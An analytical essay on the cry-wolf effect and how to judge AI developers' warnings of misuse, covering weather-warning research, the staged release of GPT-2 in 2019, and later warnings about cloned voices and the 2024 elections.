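After five warnings came to nothing, the hospital's head of security had reason to lower her estimate of the next one by only about three percentage points. Real people may react much more strongly, or hardly at all. The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to take a warning less seriously after false alarms. Much of the research on it concerns automatic alarms and weather warnings. Bad weather is a familiar danger, and the government forecasters who warn of tornadoes earn nothing extra by frightening people, so the results apply only partly to AI developers.

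### False alarms in the laboratory

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral thesis in psychology, reviews experiments in which people reacted more slowly to an alarm the more often it was false. Some people also match probabilities, responding to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be real.

Probability matching would be a mistake for the hospital. In the worked example, 25% of the developer's warnings were right, and emergency updates were worth ordering whenever the probability of real danger was above 15%. The head of security should therefore order the updates after every such warning. If she matched probabilities, she would order them after only one warning in four. Because she can't tell the real warnings from the false ones, this would leave the hospital exposed to about three quarters of the real dangers.

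LeClerc tested the cry-wolf effect on 388 students, who each played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in game money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Most of the students also had advice from a computer aid. LeClerc varied how likely frost had to be before the aid told them to salt, which changed the number of false alarms. His analysis left out 34 students who gave implausible temperature estimates or salted every night.

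| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) | Average trust (1 to 6) | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Students trusted the advice more as false alarms became rarer, but their trust was a poor guide to its quality. They most trusted the aid with a 40% threshold, although it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. They followed the advice most closely when the threshold was 20% or 30%. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), concluded that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and that a slight reduction in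 false alarms made no significant difference. A developer that kept quiet about borderline dangers to protect its reputation would likewise issue fewer false alarms but fail to warn of more real dangers.

The experiment's main weakness is the narrow range of reliability it tested. Even with the most reliable aid, more than half of the recommendations to salt were wrong, so the results are weak evidence about a source that is usually right. The students also had only a small cash prize at stake.

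In an earlier experiment in the thesis, the aid told students to salt on 42 nights, and 25 of those were false alarms. On average, the students followed its advice for only three nights before abandoning it. It made no difference when LeClerc explained how the aid worked and told them that following it would benefit them in the long run. He suspected that the students gave up because of the false alarms, but this experiment had no comparison group with fewer of them.

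### Tornado warnings and what people do

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears in the warned area during the warned period. The National Weather Service records these warnings, so researchers can compare places by their *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that were false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined whether differences in the false-alarm ratio across the United States helped explain tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most serious evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it concerns real deaths. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a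 warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that they did not control for.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) came closer to observing behaviour. The researchers telephoned 804 people within a month of 17 tornado events and asked what they had done. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. The researchers called this the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between the ratio and protective behaviour, but urged caution in interpreting it. People's own impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not predict what they did. On average, only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part. The respondents also lived in just 17 places, so other differences between those places,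 such as local habits or the storm itself, could have produced the result.

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied how warning errors affect people's behaviour through trust. In a large regional survey, people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. Comparing the answers with official records showed that people's impressions of accuracy depended partly on the errors they had actually experienced. These errors included missed events as well as false alarms, so a source cannot protect its credibility just by warning less. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in a storm.

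In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States through four online surveys and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having taken protective action, with the odds rising about 8% for each ten-point increase in their estimate of the false-alarm ratio. Neither the actual ratio in their county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they reported acting. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of public complacency might be overblown, and advised forecasters who were undecided about a warning to issue it.

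These were people's own reports of past storms, and many may have misremembered. People who go to the shelter every time also have more reason to notice when no tornado comes, so the surprising result could mean that taking precautions makes people more aware of false alarms, rather than that false alarms encourage precautions.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because some studies measure actual false alarms and others measure perceived ones. Lim and colleagues found that people on average estimated the false-alarm ratio in their area at 39%, while the ratio in their counties' records was about 87%. The correlation between a person's estimate and the county's record was almost exactly zero. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although most of these areas had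 ratios above 50%. Because perceived and actual ratios are almost unrelated, a study that finds an effect of one does not contradict a study that finds no effect of the other.

The two surveys are harder to reconcile on the actual false-alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues found that a ten-point increase went with 18% lower odds of action, while Lim and colleagues found odds 3% to 6% higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Given the standard errors both teams published, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Timing may explain some of it, because Trainor's team asked about a storm in the past month and Lim's team asked about one that could have happened years before. The ratios in Lim's counties also had little room to vary, since about 30% of the participants lived where every tornado warning over five years had been false.

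The studies also differ in how much a person loses by responding to a false alarm. A family that shelters from a tornado that never arrives loses perhaps half an hour and probably feels mainly relief. Lim and colleagues found that relief and gratitude were much stronger after a false alarm than during a warning, while anger was no higher. The students who salted roads paid for every false alarm, learned the result at once and then had to decide again, up to 60 times, so they had both the motive and the information to start ignoring the warnings.

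The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real, but its size depends on how burdensome it is to respond. It is likely to be weak when a precaution is easy and people take it rarely, and stronger when it is a burden each time and people soon see that it was unnecessary. Emergency software updates at a hospital are more like salting roads, which fits the second case, than like sheltering in a cellar for half an hour, which fits the first.

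### Giving a probability instead of an order

The most consistent laboratory finding is that people respond better to warnings that include a probability. LeClerc's students who saw the probability of frost alongside the aid's advice trusted the forecasts more, followed the advice more closely and made better decisions than those who saw the advice alone.

Showing students the probability along with the advice reduced their costs considerably. Students who had only a temperature forecast made decisions with an expected cost of $1,084 a night, and perfect use of the probabilities would have reduced that to $920. Advice from the aid with the correct 20% threshold lowered the cost to $1,050, achieving about a fifth of the possible saving. Adding the probability lowered it to $991, achieving more than half. Reducing false alarms helped much less, since students who had advice alone still had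 an expected cost of $1,033 at the best threshold.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, examined why a flat recommendation might do worse. In their main study, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The students knew that the loss would occur in about half the rounds. Some groups also received the exact probability for each round, some a recommendation to pay or take the risk, and some both.

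When avoiding the risk cost 75 tokens, a student who knew only the average risk should have taken it, because a 50% chance of losing 100 tokens is an expected loss of 50. A forecast was useful when it persuaded students to pay in rounds where the chance of a loss was above 75%. Probabilities did this better than recommendations, which sounded certain and so lost more of their influence when no loss occurred. Recommendations were better at keeping students to the choice they would have made anyway, and a forecast that combined the two had most of the benefits of both. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained how they had worked out the recommendations, but found little evidence that the explanation could replace the probabilities.

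A defender whose budget is already committed is in much the same position as those students. She will do nothing extra by default, so a warning has to persuade her to do more. Telling her to "act now" may work once, but if no attack follows, she will feel misled. If the developer instead gives a 25% chance of serious attacks within a year, a year without them is more likely than not, and would be only weak evidence against the developer.

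Probabilities also suit an audience with different needs. The hospital's updates were worth buying at a probability of 15% and its new records system at 40%, while a bank or a volunteer maintainer would have other thresholds. Each can compare the same probability with its own costs, whereas no single instruction would be right for all of them. LeClerc reviews field research showing that some people who ignore hurricane evacuation notices object less to false alarms than to official advice that does not consider their own situation.

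The students' probabilities in these experiments were honest and roughly correct because they came from real weather models or from the rules of the game. AI developers cannot offer such probabilities, since none has thousands of past cases from which to calculate the chance that criminals will misuse a new model. A company that wants to cause more alarm than the facts support can also write "40%" as easily as "severe". Readers have no more reason to believe the number than the word until events test it, but the number has the advantage that events can test it. If a developer gave each of 20 independent warnings a 25% probability, about five should come true, and readers would have good reason for suspicion if none did.

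In *Combating Cry Wolf*, a master's thesis on spoken alarms, Fallon (2004) found that people reacted more appropriately to alarms they perceived as urgent, and that this reduced the harm done by the cry-wolf effect. Designers of alarm systems can use this finding because they choose the wording to fit the danger. But an AI developer has an incentive to sound urgent about every model, which would make its tone uninformative.

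### When the source gains from alarm

The weather studies measure how people treat a source that makes mistakes but has no obvious reason to deceive them. Some people still suspect it of deceiving them. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, about 41% described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, but 35% described a warning that had no good cause. The examples from that 35% ranged from honest mistakes by storm spotters to deliberate falsehood, and one person said of the forecasters, "They lied to us."

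More of an AI developer's audience is likely to think this way, because the developer does have something to sell. A warning that fails because the developer honestly misjudged what criminals would do is mainly a reason to doubt its forecasts, but a claim it knew to be empty is a reason to doubt everything else it reports.

Distrust may also affect how people count false alarms. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local weather forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of their county's actual false alarm rate. We can't tell from the survey whether the trust or the belief came first. But if distrust leads people to remember more false alarms, two readers could look at the same history of AI warnings and count different numbers of them. A reader who thinks Anthropic advertises through fear will probably count a warning with no clear outcome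 as a failure, while an admirer will say that defenders acted in time. This is a reason to agree on how to score a warning before its outcome is known.

In Cai and Wang's laboratory game, senders who gained by misleading receivers still told them more than theory predicted, so ignoring an interested source completely would be a mistake. But the game didn't include a history of false alarms, and the tornado studies, which did, had no conflict of interest. A defender reading an AI warning has to allow for both. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to give people the same AI warning and the same record of past warnings, and vary only whether the warning came from a company, a government agency or a university.

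Reports by security firms can mislead in a different way, through the choice of what to report. A firm sees mainly the attacks on its own customers, and it decides which of them to write about. It has more reason to publish an attack that would worry a bank than one on a small charity that could not afford its services. Even if every report were accurate, the collection would give a distorted picture of who is under attack, just as the seller in Milgrom's model can mislead a careless buyer by choosing among true facts. A defender checking whether an AI warning came true should therefore not assume that a rise in such reports reflects an equal rise in attacks. If fear of AI attacks is good for business, firms will look harder for signs of AI and mention them more often.

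### What carries over to security teams

Security teams must respond repeatedly, and each response takes staff time. These are the conditions under which the laboratory effect was strongest. Training may not protect them from this effect. In experiments included in LeClerc's review, false alarms delayed action among maritime students monitoring an automated system and among people making medical diagnoses. None of these participants was a security professional, so the size of the effect in a hospital's security team remains a guess.

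Security warnings are harder to check than weather forecasts. Everyone knows by the next morning whether the roads froze, but a hospital that installs an emergency update and sees no attack cannot easily tell whether the update prevented one or none was coming. Some warnings that helped prevent attacks will therefore look like false alarms, and a security team that judges a source only by whether attacks follow its warnings will become too sceptical of it.

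Professionals have a large advantage because they can check part of a warning themselves. Even among the public, 55% of respondents in the surveys by Lim and colleagues said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting on the next warning. A household can do little more than look outside or turn on the television, but a security team can find out whether it runs the affected software, read the patch and try a published exploit on a test machine. For a warning about a specific vulnerability, these checks may settle the question in an afternoon, and the developer's motives hardly matter. The checks are much less useful for a claim about what a withheld model could do, and no test on the hospital's own machines can show when criminals will obtain something similar.

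Teams can also ask why an earlier warning was a false alarm. Research on driver warning systems, cited by LeClerc, found that people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. Hurricane evacuees also seem to tolerate them, since most who left home unnecessarily would leave again. A developer that explained afterwards which part of its warning was wrong would give defenders a reason to keep listening to the rest.

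People may also dismiss a true warning if the danger is slow to arrive. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier research in which tornado warnings reduced casualties when they came up to about 15 minutes ahead. Longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people decided the alarm was false when no tornado soon appeared. The comparison is loose, since tornado warnings involve minutes and security budgets involve months, but a warning that gives no date can lead to the same mistake. If the hospital's staff hear in April that attacks will come before long, some may have dismissed the warning by July, even though the developer meant the following spring.

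## GPT-2, the model withheld in 2019

The false alarm that sceptics mention most often also didn't say when the harm would happen. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced a text generator called GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any passage, sometimes coherently for a page or more. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of that size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the collection of web pages.

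### What OpenAI wrote and what people remember

OpenAI said it withheld the model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed four: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or other private information). It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI twice called the decision an experiment.

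OpenAI did not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release in the post, but newspapers did. The Independent's headline the next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), attributed the phrase to the developers. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called a headline of this kind "overwrought", although she found the model's text "astoundingly humanlike". In 2026, The Decoder still printed the phrase in quotation marks as something OpenAI had declared.

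The headline had some basis, since a laboratory that withholds a model for fear of misuse must think that releasing it carries some danger. David Luan, a vice president at OpenAI, had told Wired that a malicious person might be able to "generate high quality fake news", a remark that the World Economic Forum (2019) republished. But OpenAI had described a risk it was unsure about, and the headline stated it as fact. That makes the warning look more thoroughly refuted than it was. It also hides a weakness in the warning, which is that a developer unsure whether its model is dangerous gives defenders very little to act on.

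### Nine months of partial release

OpenAI announced no plan for gradual release in February, and may not have had one. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its policy in May and adopted *staged release*, which means publishing a model in steps while watching for misuse.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Published the paper and code for generating text |
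| May | 355 million | 23% | Published sample outputs from all four sizes and began sharing the larger models with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published a technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a detector for the model's text |

OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters. The full model came out on 5 November, according to Synced (2019), less than nine months after the announcement.

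By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None had publicly released a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding, and a few, including the AI company Hugging Face, had followed OpenAI's example. By November, larger models were public, so the delay was no longer keeping much from anyone. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

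### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI used the time to commission research, which it described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report by Irene Solaiman and others. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working at Cornell University, tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. In one group of readers, 72% judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The researchers wanted to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so a person generated the samples and periodically picked some to show to readers. The result therefore shows what GPT-2 could do with a human editor, and is weaker evidence about text posted automatically in bulk.

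The Cornell researchers also asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the size of the model, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI had said in August that the 72% result made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it said that the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model made it more inclined to release this one. Both conclusions are reasonable. Withholding the full model did little to protect people if the 774-million version was already public and nearly as convincing.

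The work on detection was more discouraging. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, and wrote that this was not accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why, suppose a website receives 100,000 comments, 1,000 of them machine-written, and a detector classifies both kinds with 95% accuracy. It flags 950 machine-written comments and 4,950 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the comments it flags. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 machine-written comments and 99 human ones.

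Attackers could make detection even harder by *fine-tuning* the model, meaning training it further on texts of their choosing. OpenAI found that this lowered the detector's accuracy, and it expected text from larger models to be harder to detect. Publishing the detector also helped anyone trying to evade it.

A third group, at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, studied how extremists could use GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this text, though they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study established that an extremist group could do this, but did not examine whether any group would, given that its members could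 write their own propaganda.

OpenAI also looked for real-world misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

### The critics of 2019 and their opponents

According to a report on The Lowdown Blog (2019), many AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 and stoking "mass hysteria". Some joked that they too had made an amazing breakthrough but could not share it because it was too dangerous.

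Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest case for release in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He divided risky technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it, whereas knowing about photo editing does protect people. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, but the public has now lived with Photoshop for thirty years and come to little harm. Zhang expected people to adapt to machine-written text in the same way, and thought that secrecy would only slow them down.

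Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered him in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He argued that people use photographs mostly to support what someone has told them in words, so they cannot treat all writing with the suspicion they apply to a picture. He worried most about *astroturfing*, the faking of popular support. Such a campaign needs thousands of short, varied comments that look as if different people wrote them, but no single comment has to persuade anyone. Even readers who know that such campaigns exist cannot tell which comments are fake. This is a good reply to the Photoshop comparison, and the weak results on detection support it.

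The two also disagreed about whether GPT-2 was a notable advance. Zhang complained that OpenAI had not properly compared it with other language models. Zelikman conceded that the design was not very new and that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power, but he thought the improvement was real. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long passage. It is scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, so lower is better. The previous record was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and people score between 1 and 2. On another test, based on Wikipedia articles, the score improved only slightly, from 18.3 to 17.48.

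Zhang's complaint about verification has held up better. He wrote that researchers need to be able to check extraordinary claims because, even if OpenAI was honest, others would not be. His own essay needed such a check. He had judged GPT-2's unselected output from the wrong web page, and had to add a correction after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out the mistake. The real unselected samples were much closer to the ones OpenAI had chosen to show than he had believed. He could correct this only because OpenAI had also published unselected samples.

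There was also some evidence for the charge that OpenAI courted the press. Wired was able to try GPT-2 when most researchers had only the small version, and got political conspiracy theories from the prompt "Hillary Clinton and George Soros". A laboratory would arrange such a demonstration if it wanted publicity, but also if it wanted the public to grow more sceptical of what it read, which was Zhang's own remedy.

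Zhang worried most about open science. If a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing its work, others might follow, and researchers would waste time rebuilding what they could have downloaded. He was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. OpenAI never set one, but its nine-month delay was fairly close to what he had asked for.

Zelikman thought GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet" and expected a copy to be online within months. His main argument was that researchers should work out their rules on "lower-consequence examples" before harder ones arrived. In a section of the essay headed "Legislation Needs Hype", he also admitted that refusing outright to release the model would stir people more than delaying it would. He was openly defending raising more alarm than the danger justified, but he did not address how this could make the next warning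 harder to believe.

### Scoring the three claims

OpenAI was largely right that GPT-2 could write coherent text that might deceive people. Readers in the Cornell study believed its text nearly as often as they believed a newspaper's. OpenAI had also disclosed that the model wrote about fires burning under water and that, even on familiar subjects, only about half its attempts were reasonable. Zhang noticed that the unicorns in GPT-2's best-known sample had one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

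The misuse claim has held up much less well. The Decoder wrote in 2026 that the feared harms "never materialized". The evidence from 2019 is weaker than it looks, however, because OpenAI had only just released the full model when it reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, so the finding covered only the smaller versions. Successful astroturfing is also hard to spot, and the best detector was not good enough to find it. Still, OpenAI had feared deception "at scale", which would probably have left some trace in the years that followed.

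The delay itself probably could not have prevented the harm for long. More than five groups had rebuilt the model within about six months, and Zelikman himself pointed out that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from such a tool, could easily afford to make their own. More likely, GPT-2 was not useful enough to do much harm. A propagandist who has to throw away half the output and check the rest for errors saves little by using the model instead of hiring a writer. OpenAI seems to have thought much the same, since it wrote in November that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

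OpenAI gave no date, so its timing claim cannot be scored strictly. It withheld the model immediately, which implied that the danger was close, but it also wrote that it expected such concerns to grow over time.

### Wrong, early or a rehearsal

People who call the warning wrong are right about GPT-2 and misuse, but cheap machine-written text did cause trouble later. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, told reporters in 2026 that his project had been receiving "AI slop", machine-written security reports that were obviously wrong or poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, wrote that he was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports. Such reports burdened the people who had to read them, which is close to what OpenAI meant by automated spam.

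This modestly supports the view that OpenAI was early. The two maintainers' accounts do not measure how much of the world's spam is now machine-written, and they do not cover elections or propaganda. Kroah-Hartman found the bad reports "kind of funny", and his remarks were about how much the reports had suddenly improved. To show that OpenAI's fears about disinformation later came true, we would need to know how much propaganda machines produce and whether it changes what people believe or do. A count of machine-written pages would not be enough, because it would include harmless product descriptions along with forged news stories.

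Calling a warning "early" is also too generous without a time limit, since any warning about a technology that keeps improving can come true eventually. A newspaper that bought a detector in 2019 would have had a tool built for GPT-2's text, and OpenAI itself expected text from later models to be harder to detect. A warning that came seven years before the problem was hardly more useful to that newspaper than a false one.

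The third reading, that GPT-2 was a rehearsal, has the best support in the documents. OpenAI called the decision an experiment on the first day, so its staff did not invent the explanation after the harm failed to appear. But few people followed the rehearsed procedure afterwards. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that staged release was not much use for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. According to The Decoder, the industry mostly chose to test its models, add safeguards and then release them. A rehearsal does not damage trust in later warnings so long as everyone knows that it is a rehearsal, but newspapers reported this one as an emergency, and the public remembered it that way.

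### GPT-2 as a byword in 2026

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, commentators immediately compared it to GPT-2, but they drew opposite lessons. Marcus treats the two cases as the same routine and notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the scare. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* opens by recalling that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, had insisted during the GPT-2 episode that the world needed time to prepare. It concludes that his warnings "should not be dismissed". The Greek magazine LiFO argued that he might be right this time, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined Anthropic's project. A rival's support is some evidence for the warning, although joining cost Google little because Anthropic was paying the first $100 million of the project's costs.

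Commentators also disagree about how ignorance affects the case for caution. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, thinks OpenAI was cautious because it did not know what GPT-2 could do, while Anthropic held its model back because it knew exactly what that model could do. A commenter in AbuAssar's *GPT-2* (2026), a discussion thread for programmers, argued instead that caution was fairer in 2019, when good machine-written text was a complete unknown, and that it is a marketing gimmick to call a model dangerous now that people understand the social effects better. Romero has the stronger case on capability, since experience with chatbots is little help in judging whether a model can break into a server.

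The cases differ most in what outsiders can check. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An OpenBSD developer can run the attack on a spare machine and see whether it crashes. Nobody could test the harm that OpenAI feared this way, because researchers could measure whether readers believed an article but could not reproduce the damage to public debate in a laboratory. The programmer Simon Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that Anthropic's caution was justified.

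GPT-2 is therefore evidence mainly against forecasts of misuse, since extremists in 2019 apparently did not carry out an attack that was possible. Even for misuse, the comparison with models that can write working exploits is loose. Such a model removes a more serious obstacle than GPT-2 did, because many criminals cannot produce an exploit themselves, whereas propagandists could already write.

One old case should not change a defender's estimate much. In the hospital example, the head of security gave a warning a 17.5% chance of being right before she looked at the developer's record. If she treated the GPT-2 warning as completely wrong, and counted it against Anthropic because several of the people involved later moved there, her estimate would fall to about 16.8%, still above the 15% at which the emergency updates were worth buying.

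## Other developer warnings compared with what happened

The case of GPT-2, the model withheld in 2019, lowered the hospital's estimate by less than one percentage point. A defender can learn more from a list of warnings than from this one case, but she should decide how to score them before looking up how they turned out.

### Rules for scoring

Each entry starts with the exact claim and its date. The wording should come from the developer's own statement where possible, because headlines tend to make warnings sound more certain. If a warning contains several claims, each gets its own verdict.

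The next step is to set a deadline for each warning. If the developer gave a range, such as two to three years, the deadline is the end of the range. If it gave no date but asked other people to act, the deadline is two years after the warning. That gives a harm time to show up in annual crime figures without leaving the warning open so long that it can't be proved wrong. Two years is a judgement, and a stricter or more lenient scorer could choose another period, as long as it applied to every warning.

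There are five possible verdicts:

- **Borne out:** the predicted thing happened by the deadline.
- **Borne out late:** it happened after the deadline.
- **Not borne out:** the deadline passed, and people who looked for the predicted thing did not find it.
- **Cannot be scored:** the wording was too vague to fail, or the public evidence is too thin to decide.
- **Still open:** the deadline has not arrived.

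A developer that says only that something "may" happen, without giving a date or asking anyone to act, can never be wrong, so it should get no credit if the thing happens.

### The prevention problem

A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm, because their precautions may prevent the harm it predicted. Suppose a real danger has an 80% chance of causing visible harm by a given date if nobody prepares, and no harm ever follows an empty warning. If nobody prepares and no harm appears by that date, the odds that the warning was empty rise fivefold, because a real danger would have caused no visible harm only 20% of the time.

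Suppose instead that defenders do prepare, and that this reduces a real danger's chance of causing harm from 80% to 20%. A real danger would then cause no harm 80% of the time, so seeing no harm shifts the odds against the warning by only 1.25 to one. A reader who initially gave the warning a 50% chance of being real should lower that to about 17% if defenders did not prepare and about 44% if they did.

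Developers can abuse this argument, because if every year without the predicted harm counts as a success, no warning can be shown to be wrong. A developer deserves the benefit of the doubt only when someone can identify what defenders did and explain how it could have prevented the harm. The best evidence comes from comparing defenders who ignored the warning with those who acted on it. If hospitals that skipped the emergency updates suffered no more break-ins than hospitals that installed them, the updates probably don't explain why there were so few. Records of blocked attempts also help, although they usually come from the company that did the blocking.

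### Cloned voices

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024) described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had built it in late 2022 and already used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT, but allowed only a small group of partners to create custom voices with it. The company wrote that such imitation had "serious risks", especially in an election year, and encouraged phasing out voice checks for access to bank accounts. A follow-up that June, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), repeated the advice and disclosed that OpenAI had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, so the private warning came well before the public one.

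Microsoft's researchers were more guarded about their speech model. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that it matched or beat human recordings on two standard collections of speech. They called it "purely a research project", said they had no plans to release it, and wrote that it "may carry potential risks" such as impersonation. Live Science, in the headline of *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'*, turned this into a claim by scientists that the model was "too dangerous to release", much as newspapers had done with GPT-2.

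Independent studies support what OpenAI said about voice cloning. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, a later study found that clones sounded as realistic as recordings of people. These results are about voice cloning in general and cannot show how good the two withheld models were.

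Criminals did use cloned voices, though the losses that can be traced to them are small. Victims linked AI to 22,364 of the complaints they made to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Those complaints involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost in all. The news site PPC Land reported that "distress scams" using cloned voices, in which a caller typically poses as a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI total.

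The true figure is probably higher than $893 million, which SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article for security professionals, argued was a minimum. Someone fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned, and so would not mention AI in a complaint. Cloned voices may also have been used in frauds that the FBI counts separately, such as the AI-linked business email fraud that cost victims over $30 million. The 2025 report was the first to separate out AI, so there is no earlier figure to measure growth against.

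OpenAI's warning proved correct about both capability and misuse within two years. OpenAI had not predicted how large the harm would be, so the modest losses do not count against the warning. As of June 2024, it had not released Voice Engine widely and Microsoft had no plans to release VALL-E 2, so the criminals were presumably using other companies' tools. OpenAI had allowed for this when it urged society to prepare "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". If a bank took the advice and dropped its voice checks, the thefts this prevented would not appear in the FBI's figures. The Microsoft team's sentence about potential risks cannot be tested, because it would have been true whatever happened.

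### The elections of 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that AI models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was one of his "areas of greatest concern". He mentioned the election due the following year, so his warning can be checked against what happened by November 2024. In February 2024 twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections.

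By then a clear case of misuse had occurred. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission ruled within weeks that its restrictions on automated calls covered AI voices and later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

Researchers who looked for a larger effect after the elections did not find one. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections collected by Wired magazine. They found no intention to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation that fact-checkers had identified on its platforms, though it has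 an interest in reporting a low number. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. It attributed this largely to a shortage of data on how such content affects voters, so it could have missed a small effect.

Altman was right that people would misuse AI in the campaign. But by the deadline, the evidence had not confirmed the fear that made his warning important, that AI would manipulate voters on a scale that mattered.

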